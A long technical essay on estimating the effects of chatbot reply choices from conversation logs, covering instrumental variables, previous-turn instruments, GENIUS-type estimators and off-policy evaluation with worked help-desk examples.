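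Independence was harder to achieve in their analysis of 4.4 million WildChat replies, where they measured congestion by the hour. In busy hours, users wrote shorter messages and were less likely to be in the United States. When the researchers compared only models in use during the same hour, the difference in message length disappeared and the difference in location shrank by more than half. The estimated fall in the chance of another message also shrank, from 3.5 to 1.8 points per unit of slowness. The F-statistic was 10,068 with this restriction and 58,073 without it, although the unrestricted estimate was less credible.

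Exclusion is uncertain too. An overloaded server can slow down the whole page, and answers on busy days contained less reasoning text. Chen, Zhu and Zheng acknowledge both problems.

Their estimate also shows how speed could bias results from other instruments. Suppose a company uses follow-up messages as its outcome, and a new model makes direct answers 5 points more common but takes twice as long to reply. If the longer wait reduced the follow-up rate by 1.3 points, it would lower the estimated effect of a direct answer by 1.3 / 5 = 0.26, or 26 points.

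### Fallback to a smaller model

Some services switch users to a smaller model when they reach a usage limit. freeCodeCamp proposes using this switch as an instrument to estimate the effect of the better model, and demonstrates the method on 50,000 simulated users. In the simulation, the better model raises task completion by 6 percentage points but also gets the harder questions, so an ordinary regression estimates an effect of only 3.3 points. Two-stage least squares estimates 6.0.

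The demonstration works because the simulation triggers the fallback at random, with 15% probability. The tutorial argues that real limits depend on total traffic, not on any one user's question. Limits on individual accounts, however, depend on how much each user writes. People with urgent or difficult problems may well write more, so independence is the most doubtful condition.

In the help company's case, suppose 30% of urgent users and 10% of exploratory users reach the limit, and the smaller model always answers directly but is otherwise just as good:

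| | Reached the limit | Did not reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent users | 150 | 350 |
| Exploratory users | 50 | 450 |
| Share who get a direct answer | 100% | 46.25% |
| Success rate | 57.5% | 61.5% |

The ratio is −4 / 53.75, or about −7 points, which is almost as wrong as the raw comparison even though the instrument is very strong. A limit on the whole service's traffic would be a more credible instrument, especially if the company compared users who wrote just before and just after the limit took effect.

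The tutorial also miscounts the compliers, which are the queries that switch models because of the fallback. It counts all 7,575 queries that triggered a fallback, but most of these would have gone to the cheaper model anyway. Its first stage shows that the fallback changes the model for only about 32% of queries. The compliers are disproportionately harder queries, so the effect on them may differ from the effect on a typical query.

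### Partial checks

Comparing recorded characteristics across values of the instrument can reveal a failure of independence, as it did for the busy hours in WildChat, but it can't rule out differences in hidden intent. If the log contains nothing related to urgency, the users who reached the limit will look like everyone else.

Researchers can partly test exclusion in groups whose replies the instrument can't change. Ni and colleagues found no significant effects on their main outcomes among the agents who had access to the AI assistant but never used it, about 18% of those with access. This supports exclusion but doesn't establish it, because agents who did use the assistant may also have learned from suggestions they read and didn't send.

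The help company could look at password-reset requests, which the bot might answer directly under either prompt. If the new prompt raises success by 2 points for these requests, it must affect users in some other way. If this other effect is the same for export problems, the company can subtract it and get (5 − 2) / 30 = 10 points. It should choose the group by what users wrote before the reply.

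A company with several instruments can compare their estimates. Prompts A and B gave estimates of 6.7 and 20 points, which suggests that at least one of them affected success in another way or that they changed the replies to different users. Agreement between estimates is weaker evidence that they are right, because two prompts with the same side effect can bias them by the same amount.

The company can also calculate how large a direct effect would account for its entire result. With the original prompt, a direct effect of 3 points would be enough to reduce the estimate from 10 to zero. With a prompt that makes direct answers only 5 points more common, an effect of half a point would be enough.

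## Using the previous turn as an instrument

A chatbot's previous reply might serve as an instrument when a company has none from outside the conversation, such as an old A/B test or an overloaded server. The previous reply is part of the input to the next one, so it may change what the bot writes next, and any log of longer conversations contains it. Fu, Qi and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Human-Guided Human-Machine Interaction with Private Information*, work out when a previous turn can serve as an instrument even though it also affects the outcome directly. Their method doesn't need exclusion, a condition that is hard to meet with most outside instruments. But it needs the hidden information to be new at every turn, and a user's intent usually lasts for the whole conversation.

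### A game with private information

Fu and colleagues describe a game in which two players take turns and share a goal. Alice is a human who guides Bob, a machine. On her turn, Alice sees the state of the game, Bob's last action, and some private information of her own. She acts and receives a reward, the state changes, and Bob takes his turn in the same way. In one of their examples, a person trains a customer-service chatbot by asking it questions. Bob's private information is the chatbot's weaknesses, which the person can't see. These weaknesses can affect both what Alice does and how well it works, so they confound any simple comparison of her actions.

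The aim is to find good policies for both players from records of earlier games, without playing new ones, which is called offline reinforcement learning. To deal with the confounding, Fu and colleagues use Bob's last action as an instrument for Alice's current one. Bob's last action must influence what Alice does and, among cases with the same recorded information, be unrelated to his current private information. They justify the second condition by assuming that private information is memoryless, meaning that at each step it is independent of everything that happened earlier, given what the analyst has recorded at that step.

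They don't assume exclusion, because a chatbot's answer can obviously affect a customer's satisfaction directly.

In the 2022 version, the machine has the hidden information, whereas at the help company the user knows something the log doesn't contain. The published version, by Fu, Qi and colleagues (2025), swaps the roles, which fits the company's case. Bob is now a human with private information and Alice is a machine, though the example is video recommendation instead of a chatbot. The published version also adds a simulation study, since the 2022 version has proofs but no experiment.

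### Three ways to use an earlier turn

Once the hidden information belongs to the user, an analyst could use an earlier turn in three ways, and they answer different questions.

A company that wants to know whether users do better if they send an error code could use the bot's previous reply as an instrument for the user's next message. Suppose that asking a clarifying question, rather than answering directly, raises the share of users who send a code from 20% to 70%, and that sending one raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points. The question then adds 5 points to the success rate through the codes. But suppose a direct answer also adds 5 points, by giving users something to try straight away. The success rate is then the same after either reply, and the estimated effect of the error code is zero. Independence is believable if the bot chose the previous reply at random, but exclusion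 isn't, because the reply can also affect success directly. The estimate also concerns what users write, while the company wants to know what its bot should write.

The published version uses the user's message as an instrument for the bot's reply. This is the least convincing of the three. What users want shapes what they write, so the message is related to hidden intent almost by definition. The message also describes the user's problem, and some problems are harder to solve than others. An analyst who has the message should adjust for it as part of the complete input.

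Finally, the previous reply could be an instrument for the current reply. This addresses the company's question, and the instrument at least comes from the chatbot's software rather than from the user. Whether it works depends on how the chatbot chose the previous reply and how that reply affected the user.

### Intent that lasts from one turn to the next

Suppose the help company looks at users who have received two replies. The bot read the memory note both times, but the note is missing from the log. The previous reply was a direct answer for 80% of urgent users and 20% of exploratory users. For both types of user, a previous direct answer makes the current reply 20 percentage points more likely to be direct. Suppose also, in the method's favor, that the previous reply has no direct effect on success. The success rates after each kind of current reply are the same as before, so the true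 effect is still +10 points.

| | Previous reply was a question | Previous reply was direct | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of users who are urgent | 20% | 80% | +60 |
| Urgent users who get a direct answer now | 70% | 90% | +20 |
| Exploratory users who get a direct answer now | 10% | 30% | +20 |
| All users who get a direct answer now | 22% | 78% | +56 |
| All users who succeed | 66.2% | 53.8% | −12.4 |

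The analyst sees only the last two rows. Their ratio is −12.4 / 56, or about −22 points. A raw comparison of users by their current reply gives about −12 points, so using the instrument makes the error worse.

Only 20 of the 56 points in the first stage come from the previous reply's influence on the bot. The other 36 arise because users who got a direct answer last time are mostly urgent, and the bot tends to answer urgent users directly at every turn. The extra direct answers raise the success rate by 2 points, while the larger share of urgent users lowers it by 14.4 points.

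With 1,000 users, the first-stage F-statistic is about 457, partly because the instrument is confounded. An analyst who checked the instrument's strength in the usual way would be encouraged, since this is far above the common threshold of 10.

Fu and colleagues argue that independence is reasonable because Bob's previous action happens before his current private information arrives. But this order doesn't make them independent if the new information resembles the old. For example, a user with a meeting in ten minutes still has the meeting after the bot's first reply. The assumption is doubtful in their original example too, since a chatbot that is bad at spreadsheets in one turn will probably be bad at them in the next.

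A small amount of persistence can cause a large error. If 54% of the users with a previous direct answer were urgent, and 46% of the others, the estimate would be about zero. The previous reply changes success by only 2 points through its effect on the current reply, so a slight difference in the mix of users can cancel that change.

The same calculation applies when the user's message is the instrument. If 80% of urgent users and 20% of exploratory users wrote "as soon as possible", and the phrase made a direct answer 20 percentage points more likely, the estimate would again be −22.

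### Why a random previous reply may not be enough

If a coin toss had instead decided the previous reply, urgent and exploratory users would have been equally likely to get a direct answer. But the comparison would take place one turn later, and the previous reply might have affected which users were still in the conversation.

Some users may leave after a direct answer, so the log of second replies can contain a selected group even though the coin toss was fair. Suppose 40% of urgent users and 20% of exploratory users leave after a direct answer, while everyone who gets a question stays to answer it. Among the users who receive another reply, about 43% are urgent if the previous reply was direct and 50% if it was a question. With the same reply and success rates as in the table, the estimate is now 24 points instead of 10.

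Adjusting for the user's latest message can cause a similar problem. Suppose half of users are urgent, half are exploratory, and everyone stays. After a question, 80% of urgent users and 20% of exploratory users send a short message, while after a direct answer 60% of both types do. Among users who sent short messages, 80% of those who got a question are urgent, compared with half of those who got a direct answer. Fu and colleagues' independence condition applies to cases with the same current state, and in a chat that state includes the message the user just sent in response to the instrument.

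### An estimator that allows a direct effect

Suppose that a coin toss decided the previous reply, every user stayed, and the analyst doesn't adjust for the latest message. Exclusion still fails because a previous direct answer gives users something to try, which raises their chance of success by 5 points whatever the bot writes next. The previous direct answer also raises the share of direct answers at the current turn from 65% to 85% among urgent users and from 5% to 25% among exploratory ones.

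Overall, the share of direct answers rises from 35% to 55%. This 20-point increase adds 2 points to the success rate, and the previous turn's direct effect adds another 5. The usual ratio is therefore 7 / 20, or 35 points, while the true effect of the current reply is 10 points.

Tchetgen Tchetgen, Sun and Walter (2017), in *The GENIUS Approach to Robust Mendelian Randomization Inference*, propose an estimator for this situation. They developed it for medical research that uses genetic markers as instruments, where a marker may influence the outcome by more than one route. In important cases it reduces to a method that Lewbel published in 2012 and that economists use widely. The estimator relies on the instrument changing how much the treatment varies, as well as its average. For two possible previous replies, it is

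effect = (covariance of current reply and success after a direct answer − the same covariance after a question) / (variance of current reply after a direct answer − the same variance after a question).

The current reply counts as 1 if it is direct and 0 if it is a question. If a share r of users get a direct answer, its variance is r(1 − r). The analyst can calculate everything in this table from the log:

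| | Previous reply was a question | Previous reply was direct |
|---|---|---|
| Share who get a direct answer now | 35% | 55% |
| Success rate after a direct answer now | 52.1% | 61.8% |
| Success rate after a question now | 61.9% | 70.0% |
| Variance of the current reply | 0.2275 | 0.2475 |
| Covariance of current reply and success | −0.02225 | −0.02025 |

The covariances differ by 0.002 and the variances by 0.02, so the estimate is 0.10, or 10 points, which is correct.

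Among users whose previous reply was a question, the covariance between their current reply and their success has two parts. The first is the effect of a direct answer multiplied by the variance of the current reply, 0.10 × 0.2275. The second comes from urgency. Half of the users are urgent, and they get direct answers 60 percentage points more often and succeed 30 percentage points less often, which contributes 0.25 × 0.6 × (−0.3) = −0.045. The urgency part is also −0.045 among users whose previous reply was direct, so subtracting one group's covariance from the other's removes it and leaves the effect of a direct answer multiplied by the difference in the variance of the current reply. The previous reply's own 5-point effect doesn't matter, because everyone within a group had the same previous reply.

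*Identification and Inference with Invalid Instruments* (2024), a review of such methods, notes that this approach can work even if every available instrument directly affects the outcome. Most other methods for dealing with invalid instruments need some valid ones.

### Dividing by a very small number

The method's weakness in this example is the 0.02 in the denominator, which multiplies any error in the covariances by 50, including ordinary sampling error. With 1,000 conversations, the 95% margin of error is about 146 percentage points either way, which is useless for an effect that can't exceed 100 points. With 100,000 conversations, it is about 15 points. Reducing it to 10 points would take about 214,000 conversations.

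The denominator can also be exactly zero. Suppose a previous direct answer raised the share of direct answers by more, from 65% to 95% among urgent users and from 5% to 35% among exploratory ones. The overall shares would be 35% after a question and 65% after a direct answer, so the variance would be 0.35 × 0.65 in both cases. The two covariances are also equal, so the formula gives 0 / 0. More data would not help, even though a 30-point change makes the instrument stronger in the ordinary sense.

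For shares r₀ and r₁, the difference in variance is (r₁ − r₀)(1 − r₀ − r₁). It is zero whenever the two shares add up to 100%, as they also do in the example with lasting intent (22% and 78%). The method works better when direct answers are rare, or very common, after both kinds of previous reply. With shares of 5% and 35%, the denominator would be 0.18, nine times as large as in the main example.

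*GENIUS-MAWII* (2021), which extends the estimator to many weak instruments, includes a test for this problem. The analyst subtracts each user's predicted reply from the actual one, squares the result, and uses an F-statistic to check whether the squares depend on the instrument. The paper recommends a value above 2 for its own estimator. In the help company's example, F is already about 8.7 with 1,000 conversations, when the margin of error is still 146 points. The analyst should therefore treat a low F as a warning but also check the confidence interval, because F can be high even when the company has too little data.

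### The conditions that replace exclusion

The subtraction removed the effect of urgency only because urgency contributed the same −0.045 to both groups. Fu and colleagues state the general conditions for this. Let Z be 1 if the previous reply was direct and 0 if it was a question, let V be the same for the current reply, and let H be hidden intent. Among users with the same recorded information, their model is

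E[V | Z, H] = α₀(H) + α₁(H)Z

E[Y | V, Z, H] = β₀(H) + β₁(H)V + β₂(H)Z + β₃(H)VZ.

Here α₀ is the chance of a direct answer now if the previous reply was a question, and α₁ is how much a previous direct answer adds to that chance. β₀ is the chance of success after two questions in a row. A direct answer now adds β₁, a previous direct answer adds β₂, and β₃ is any extra gain or loss from having both. Because each reply is either a question or a direct answer, these formulas can describe any pattern of replies and outcomes.

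Fu and colleagues replace exclusion with the requirement that seven covariances be zero. Across users, α₀ and α₁ must each be uncorrelated with β₁, β₂ and β₃, and α₁ must also be uncorrelated with β₀. Only α₀ and β₀ may be correlated. Urgent users can therefore get more direct answers and succeed less often, as in the example, but urgency can't also change how much a reply helps or how strongly the previous reply influences the bot.

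These are demanding conditions for a chatbot. Each row below changes one thing in the example while keeping the overall shares of direct answers at 35% and 55% and the average effect of the current direct answer at +10:

| Change to the example | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| No change | +10 |
| A previous direct answer adds 6 points for urgent users and 4 for exploratory users, instead of 5 for both | +25 |
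| After a question, the bot answers 68% of urgent and 2% of exploratory users directly, instead of 65% and 5% | +32.5 |
| A direct answer now adds 20 points for urgent users and nothing for exploratory users, instead of 10 for both | −20 |

All of these changes are plausible. A fix that arrives one turn earlier is probably worth more to someone in a hurry. A clarifying question is meant to get users to reveal what they need, so the bot should be better at telling the two types apart after asking one. And if direct answers help urgent users more, a well-designed bot will give them more direct answers, a relationship that the conditions rule out. In that last case the estimate is −20 even though direct answers harm nobody.

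The usual ratio also depends on assumptions, but an analyst who could bound the direct effect could also bound the ratio's error. It is much harder to judge whether an unobservable covariance is close enough to zero.

### Three equations with only two pieces of information

Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues' basic estimator leaves out β₃, the interaction between the two replies. Fu and colleagues consider this a serious omission, arguing that a customer's satisfaction depends on how well the question and the answer work together. The interaction also matters to the help company, because a direct answer is likely to be better if the bot has just asked what the user meant.

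Their theorem is meant to recover the averages of β₁, β₂ and β₃ over users. It consists of three equations, which hold within each group of users with the same recorded information. Let z̄ be the share of users whose previous reply was direct, and r(Z) the share who get a direct answer now, given the previous reply. The equations are:

(1) E[(Z − z̄)(V − r(Z))Y] = E[(Z − z̄)(V − r(Z))V]β₁ + E[Z(Z − z̄)(V − r(Z))V]β₃

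(2) E[(Z − z̄)Y] = E[(Z − z̄)V]β₁ + E[Z(Z − z̄)]β₂ + E[Z(Z − z̄)V]β₃

(3) Cov(Z(Z − z̄), (V − r(Z))Y) = Cov(Z(Z − z̄), (V − r(Z))V)β₁ + Cov(Z(Z − z̄), (V − r(Z))VZ)β₃

The 2022 text of the theorem repeats equation (2) and omits equation (3), which appears as a lemma in the appendix. It also has β₁ instead of β₃ at the end of equation (1).

Even with these corrections, the equations don't have the unique solution that the theorem requires. Fu and colleagues assume that each action has two possible values, which makes equation (3) redundant. Because Z is either 0 or 1, Z² = Z, and so Z(Z − z̄) = (1 − z̄)Z. Substituting this into equation (3) makes every term (1 − z̄) times the corresponding term of equation (1), so only two equations remain for three unknowns.

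The example makes the problem concrete. After dividing both sides by 0.25, equation (1) becomes

0.002 = 0.02β₁ + 0.2475β₃.

The true values, β₁ = 0.10 and β₃ = 0, satisfy it, but so do β₁ = 0.40 with β₃ = −0.024 and β₁ = −0.20 with β₃ = +0.024. The analyst therefore can't use the equations to tell a large benefit from a large harm without knowing the interaction to within a couple of percentage points.

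If the analyst assumes no interaction, equation (1) reduces to Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues' estimator and gives β₁ = 10 points. Equation (2) then gives β₂ = 5 points, the direct effect of the previous reply. Both values are correct in the example, but only because it has no interaction. Equation (3) might become informative if the previous turn had three or more levels, such as reply length, but the model would then also have to assume that effects are linear across levels, which two-valued replies didn't require.

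This approach also needs a lot of data. Fu and colleagues show that, under additional assumptions, the estimation error shrinks in proportion to n^(−a/(2a + 2s + d)), where n is the number of conversations, a measures how smoothly the effects vary with the recorded information, s measures how hard the equations are to solve, and d is the number of recorded variables. With a = 2, s = 1 and d = 10, the exponent is −1/8, so halving the error takes 256 times as many conversations. Describing a conversation takes far more than ten variables, and a larger d makes the error shrink even more slowly.

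To choose a policy, Fu and colleagues consider all the effects compatible with the data and pick the pair of policies with the best worst case. This protects against overconfidence when some actions are rare in the data, but not against a failure of the conditions, because the true effects may then lie outside the range considered.

### How much earlier replies change later ones

The previous reply can be a useful instrument only if it affects the current one. Two studies from 2026 measured how much chatbots' earlier replies affect their later ones.

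*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used conversations in which a simulated user revealed a task bit by bit. It replaced all of the assistant's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages unchanged, and had the same model write the final answer again. Across 2,973 conversations with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, the average score rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1.

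This small average is the net result of large changes in both directions. Without its earlier replies, DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.149 lower. Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that required calling software functions and fell by 0.133 on coding tasks. Among the pass-or-fail tasks, 303 of 595 failures became successes and 195 of 1,329 successes became failures, so the result changed in about a quarter of the conversations.

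The length of the earlier replies doesn't explain this. In a subset of 264 conversations, scores rose by 0.069 with the single word and by 0.068 when Li and colleagues repeated the word to match the original reply's length.

They also replaced one earlier reply at a time in 237 conversations where the model had done worse than when it was given the whole task in a single message. On average, 57.6% of the replacements in a conversation made no difference to the score, 31.5% raised it and 10.8% lowered it. Some of these differences were noise, because when the team reran 60 of the replacements with the largest effects, only 43 gave the same kind of result in all three runs, even with the temperature at zero. A reply's distance from the end of the conversation had almost no bearing on its effect, so an analyst can't assume that the influence of older replies has faded by the time the bot writes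 the current one.

For the help company, these results give general support for relevance, although Li and colleagues measured the quality of the final answer, not whether the bot asked a question. They weaken the case for exclusion. If an earlier reply makes the next answer more or less accurate, it affects the user's success by a route other than the kind of reply. The effect also varies in size by task. An analyst can compare users with the same task if the log records it, but the effect could easily also vary between types of user that the log doesn't distinguish. Because the study kept the user's messages fixed, it also leaves out any effects of users reacting to a different reply.

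In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) used real conversations from WildChat and a similar collection, ShareLM, and found that models often carry errors and habits of style from one reply to the next. In one case, a user asked for code to group data with one technique and later asked for a different technique. The model kept a setting that suited only the first, and the new code had a bug. When the earlier reply was removed, the model wrote correct code. Replacing earlier replies with one-sentence summaries also made the models' new responses about 25% shorter. So a previous reply can change the length and correctness of the current reply as well as its kind, and each of these could affect whether the user succeeds.

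Huang and colleagues also had a language model judge how much each later user message depended on the earlier conversation. It classed 36.4% of them as self-contained, meaning that a chatbot could respond without seeing the rest of the conversation. Memoryless intent is most plausible for these messages, because the user may have moved on to something new. But the previous reply probably also has the least influence on how the chatbot responds to them, so the instrument is likely to be weak. When a user is still working on the same task, the previous reply has more influence on the next one, but the intent behind the two requests is probably the same. Intent may carry over even to a completely new question, because the same person is asking and may, for example, still be in a hurry.

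The 36.4% may not apply to a help desk. Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, trained a classifier to tell which of three public collections a conversation came from, using only the user's messages. It was right 72.5% of the time, and 68.8% with only the first message, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Its accuracy fell by only 3 to 6 points when they compared pairs of collections matched on topic, on what users wanted the chatbot to do, on how later messages related to earlier ones, and on length. Since people use different services so differently, a company needs figures from its own conversations.

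The help company could get them by taking stored inputs, swapping the previous reply for one of the other kind, and counting how often the bot then answers directly. But the counts will match the deployed bot only if the stored inputs include the memory notes. A company that has kept those notes can estimate the propensity of each current reply by replay, so it doesn't need to use the previous reply as an instrument.

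## Evaluating a different chatbot over whole conversations

A company that wants to replace its chatbot needs to know the effect of the whole policy, which includes every reply and everything users write in response. Off-policy evaluation can in principle estimate this from conversations with the old bot, as it did for single replies, but the data it needs grows very quickly with the number of turns.

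### Why re-scoring old transcripts fails

After the first turn, users' messages in the logged conversations are responses to the old bot. This is a problem for the shortcut of giving the new bot each conversation up to some point, letting it write the next reply, and having a person or another model grade that reply.

Suppose the old help bot asks a clarifying question in half of all conversations and the new one never does. After a question, 90% of users mention the file format they need, compared with 10% after a direct answer, so half of the old transcripts contain the format before the second reply. If the new bot's second reply is right 80% of the time when it knows the format and 30% when it doesn't, it will score 55% on the old transcripts. Only 10% of its own users would mention the format, so it would score 35% with them. The 20-point difference comes from the old bot's questions.

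A new bot that asks more questions than the old one would have the opposite problem, because the old transcripts don't contain the answers to its questions. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty for AI agents that browse websites or play text games. Logged episodes aren't representative of what a new agent would encounter, so simply averaging their results gives a badly biased estimate of its performance.

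### Weighting whole conversations

Importance weighting gives more weight to the logged conversations that the new bot would have been more likely to produce. Let Cₜ be the complete input at turn t, Aₜ the bot's reply, H the user's hidden intent and π the reply policy. The probability of a transcript for a given user is the product, over all turns, of

P(user's message | conversation so far, H) × π(Aₜ | Cₜ).

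The first factor is the same for both bots, because it describes what this user would write after a given exchange. It therefore cancels when the analyst divides the transcript's probability under the new bot by its probability under the old one. What remains is the weight

w = product over turns of π_new(Aₜ | Cₜ) / π_old(Aₜ | Cₜ).

The average of w × Y over the log then estimates the success rate under the new bot. Hidden intent cancels out of the weight, even if it lasts for the whole conversation. This is the complete-input argument applied at every turn, so the company needs everything the old bot read before each reply. The old bot must also have had some chance of producing any sequence of replies the new bot might produce (overlap for whole sequences).

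Suppose each help-desk conversation has two replies and the bot reads the memory note both times. As before, each reply has an 80% chance of being direct for urgent users and a 20% chance for exploratory users. Urgent users succeed 30% of the time after two questions, exploratory users 60%, and each direct answer adds 10 percentage points. To evaluate a bot that always answers directly, the company can only use conversations with two direct answers:

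| | Urgent users | Exploratory users |
|---|---|---|
| Users with two direct answers, out of 500 | 320 | 20 |
| Successes among them | 160 | 16 |
| Weight, using the memory notes | 1 / 0.8² = 1.56 | 1 / 0.2² = 25 |
| Weighted successes | 250 | 400 |

The total is 650 per 1,000 users, or 65%, which is correct. Without the notes, the analyst can only count the 34% of users who got two direct answers and give each of them a weight of 1 / 0.34, which produces an estimate of 52%. The old bot's success rate is 55%, so the company would reject a change that would raise it by 10 points. The missing notes cause an error of 13 points here, compared with 9 points when there was only one reply.

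### Outcome models and doubly robust estimates

Instead of weighting conversations, an analyst can predict outcomes, starting from the last reply and working backwards. Let Qₜ(C, a) be the expected success rate if the bot gives reply a to input C at turn t and the new policy writes every later reply. At the last turn, the analyst can estimate Q with an ordinary regression of success on the input and the reply. Averaging Q over the replies the new bot would give produces

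Vₜ(C) = sum over replies a of π_new(a | C) × Qₜ(C, a).

This V becomes the outcome to predict at the previous turn, and the process repeats back to the first message. This procedure is called fitted Q-evaluation. In the example, with the notes, it gives 50% for urgent users and 80% for exploratory users, or 65% overall.

An outcome model avoids large weights, but it has to predict what happens after replies that the old bot rarely gave. An error in the prediction for the last turn also carries over to the predictions for every earlier turn.

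A doubly robust estimator uses the weights to correct the model's errors. It averages the following quantity over conversations, where wₜ is the product of the ratios up to turn t, and the observed outcome Y takes the place of V after the last reply:

V₁(C₁) + sum over turns of wₜ × [Vₜ₊₁(Cₜ₊₁) − Qₜ(Cₜ, Aₜ)].

Suppose the company's outcome model is useless and predicts 60% for everyone. The bracket is zero at the first turn and Y − 0.60 at the second. Weighted by the true propensities, the second bracket averages 0.65 − 0.60 = 0.05, so the estimate is again 65%. If the outcome model is right and the weights are wrong, the brackets average zero, so the wrong weights don't bias the estimate.

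If the notes are missing, though, both parts are wrong. The outcome model predicts 52% and the corrections average zero, so the doubly robust estimate is also 52%. Double robustness protects against a badly fitted model but not against a missing input.

### How quickly the weights become unusable

A few conversations with very large weights can determine the whole estimate. If the weights average 1, a common rule of thumb is that n weighted conversations carry about as much information as n / E[w²] ordinary ones, where E[w²] is the weights' second moment (the average of their squares). In the example, 1,000 weighted conversations carry about as much information as 320 ordinary ones if each has one reply, 75 if each has two and 16 if each has three. A conversation in which an exploratory user happened to get three direct answers would have a weight of 125.

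Even a moderate change of policy greatly reduces the effective sample size when conversations are long. If the old bot answers directly half the time and the new one about 85% of the time, the second moment is 1.5 per turn. If the turns are independent, the second moments multiply, reaching 1.5¹⁰ = 57.7 over ten turns. The effective sample size is 1 / 57.7, or about 1.7%, of the number of logged conversations. The company would need about 58,000 logged conversations to learn as much as it would from 1,000 with the new bot.

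The weights are far larger when they compare exact texts. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, measured this with competition mathematics problems. A model first attempted a problem, then received a written critique and tried again. They compared the probability of the second answer with the first attempt and critique in the prompt to its probability with only the problem in the prompt. The two policies being compared are the same model and differ only in the prompt.

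The average log-ratio for a whole answer was about 142, a factor of roughly 10⁶². The average per token was 0.13, or about 14%, but the answers were about 1,100 tokens long. If two help bots differed as much per token, a single 100-token reply would have a typical ratio of about 400,000. Song and colleagues concluded that weighting whole answers was infeasible, and their training worked better without the weights. An analyst evaluating a new bot can't drop the weights, because the unweighted average is the old bot's success rate.

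Two common remedies make the estimate less variable but can bias it. Self-normalising divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of conversations, and clipping caps each weight. In the two-reply example, a cap of 10 reduces the exploratory users' weight from 25 to 10, and the self-normalised estimate is 410 / 700, or 59%, instead of 65%.

Liu and colleagues tested the standard estimators on four agent tasks, including shopping on a simulated website. They made weaker versions of each new agent by replacing some of its actions with random ones, then checked whether the estimates ranked the versions correctly. The average rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect ranking, was −0.61 for plain importance weighting, −0.15 for the doubly robust estimator, +0.10 for fitted Q-evaluation and +0.48 for self-normalised weighting. The last figure overstates how well self-normalised weighting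 worked, because some of its high correlations came from numerical rounding. On one task with scores between 0 and 1, doubly robust estimates reached about 6 × 10²⁰.

The test put the weighting methods at an unusual disadvantage because the old agents always chose their most likely words. The token probabilities that Liu and colleagues used were therefore not the true probabilities of the logged replies. Logs from a chatbot that samples its replies are better suited to weighting, although the weights still multiply across turns.

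Liu and colleagues' own method trains a model to predict how the website or game responds, and lets the new agent interact with that model. Its average rank correlation was +0.82, but the predicted scores were far off. On one household task, it predicted scores of about 0.54 for two versions of an agent that never succeeded. The method may help a developer choose which bots to test, but not predict how many users they would help.

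The help company can keep the weights smaller by comparing kinds of reply instead of exact texts, as in the two-reply example. This works if the new bot differs from the old one only in how often it answers directly or asks a question. If the new bot also writes better direct answers, the estimate won't reflect the improvement, because the outcomes in the log followed the old bot's answers.

### An instrument at every turn

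If the log lacks part of the input, more careful weighting can't remove the confounding. *An Instrumental Variable Approach to Confounded Off-Policy Evaluation* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) uses instruments instead. Its motivating example is a company that bids to show adverts for its app on a short-video platform. The goal is to estimate how showing the advert affects downloads in the long term. Rival companies' bids are hidden, and they affect both whether the advert appears and which advert the consumer sees if it doesn't. The instrument is whether the company bids at that moment.

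For each turn, Xu and colleagues replace the propensity ratio with a weight based on the instrument. Let p₁ be the share of cases that get the action when the instrument is on, p₀ the share when it is off, and π the share under the new policy. All three can depend on the recorded situation, or state. The weights are

c(on) = (π − p₀) / (p₁ − p₀) and c(off) = (p₁ − π) / (p₁ − p₀).

The help company's earlier prompt experiment shows what these do. Direct answers made up 65% of replies with the new prompt and 35% with the old one, and the success rates were 61.5% and 58.5%. For a bot that always answers directly, π = 1, so the weights are 0.65 / 0.30 = 2.17 and −0.35 / 0.30 = −1.17. The estimate is

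2.17 × 61.5 − 1.17 × 58.5 = 65%,

using unrounded weights. This is correct, although the notes are missing. The formula draws a straight line through the two prompts' results and extends it to a bot that always answers directly.

For longer conversations, Xu and colleagues apply these weights at every turn and combine them with how the state changes from one turn to the next. They develop a weighting estimator, a doubly robust estimator, and an outcome-model estimator whose Q also depends on the instrument. The weighting estimator uses how often each policy reaches each state instead of multiplying ratios over the whole history. This keeps the weights from growing when states recur, but few long conversations reach exactly the same state.

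The conditions are stricter than those for a single reply. Relevance and independence have to hold at every turn, given the current state, and exclusion has to hold for both the outcome and the next state. A prompt that makes replies friendlier as well as more direct could violate exclusion for the next state if the friendliness changes what users write next.

The formula is also only valid if the hidden factor doesn't change the size of the action's effect. Suppose direct answers raised success from 40% to 60% for urgent users, while exploratory users always succeeded 70% of the time. The new prompt raised the share of direct answers from 40% to 90% for urgent users and from 30% to 40% for exploratory ones. The true success rate with direct answers for everyone would still be 65%, but the formula would give 70%. The line is too steep because the prompt mostly changes replies to urgent users,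 the only ones who benefit from direct answers.

To use this method, the company would have to choose the prompt at random before each reply. An ordinary A/B test doesn't do this. An account usually keeps the same prompt for weeks, so its prompt at the first turn determines its prompt at the second.

Xu and colleagues report that their estimators worked well in simulations and on data from the short-video platform. Their method suits advert auctions better than conversations because, like Fu and colleagues' method, it assumes that the hidden factor is new at each step. Rivals' bids may come close to this, but a user's deadline carries over from one message to the next. Adding the whole conversation to the state wouldn't solve the problem, because the user's earlier intent would still predict the current one.

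### Hidden factors that last

*Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding* (Kausik, Lu and colleagues, 2022) compares hidden factors that change at random at every step with ones that last, in cases where the analyst has no instrument. In the paper's setting, the hidden factor affects what happens next but doesn't directly affect the reward. The help company could fit this setting by treating "problem solved" as the last state of a conversation.

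Even if the hidden factor is new at each step, more data may not help. Kausik and colleagues construct two settings that produce identical logs, but a new policy's true values in the two settings differ by 2εT, where T is the number of steps and ε reflects how strongly the old policy responded to the hidden factor. If the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, the error can be at most T, and it can come close to T when there is no limit on how strongly the old policy responded. If the analyst knows such a limit, they can calculate bounds.

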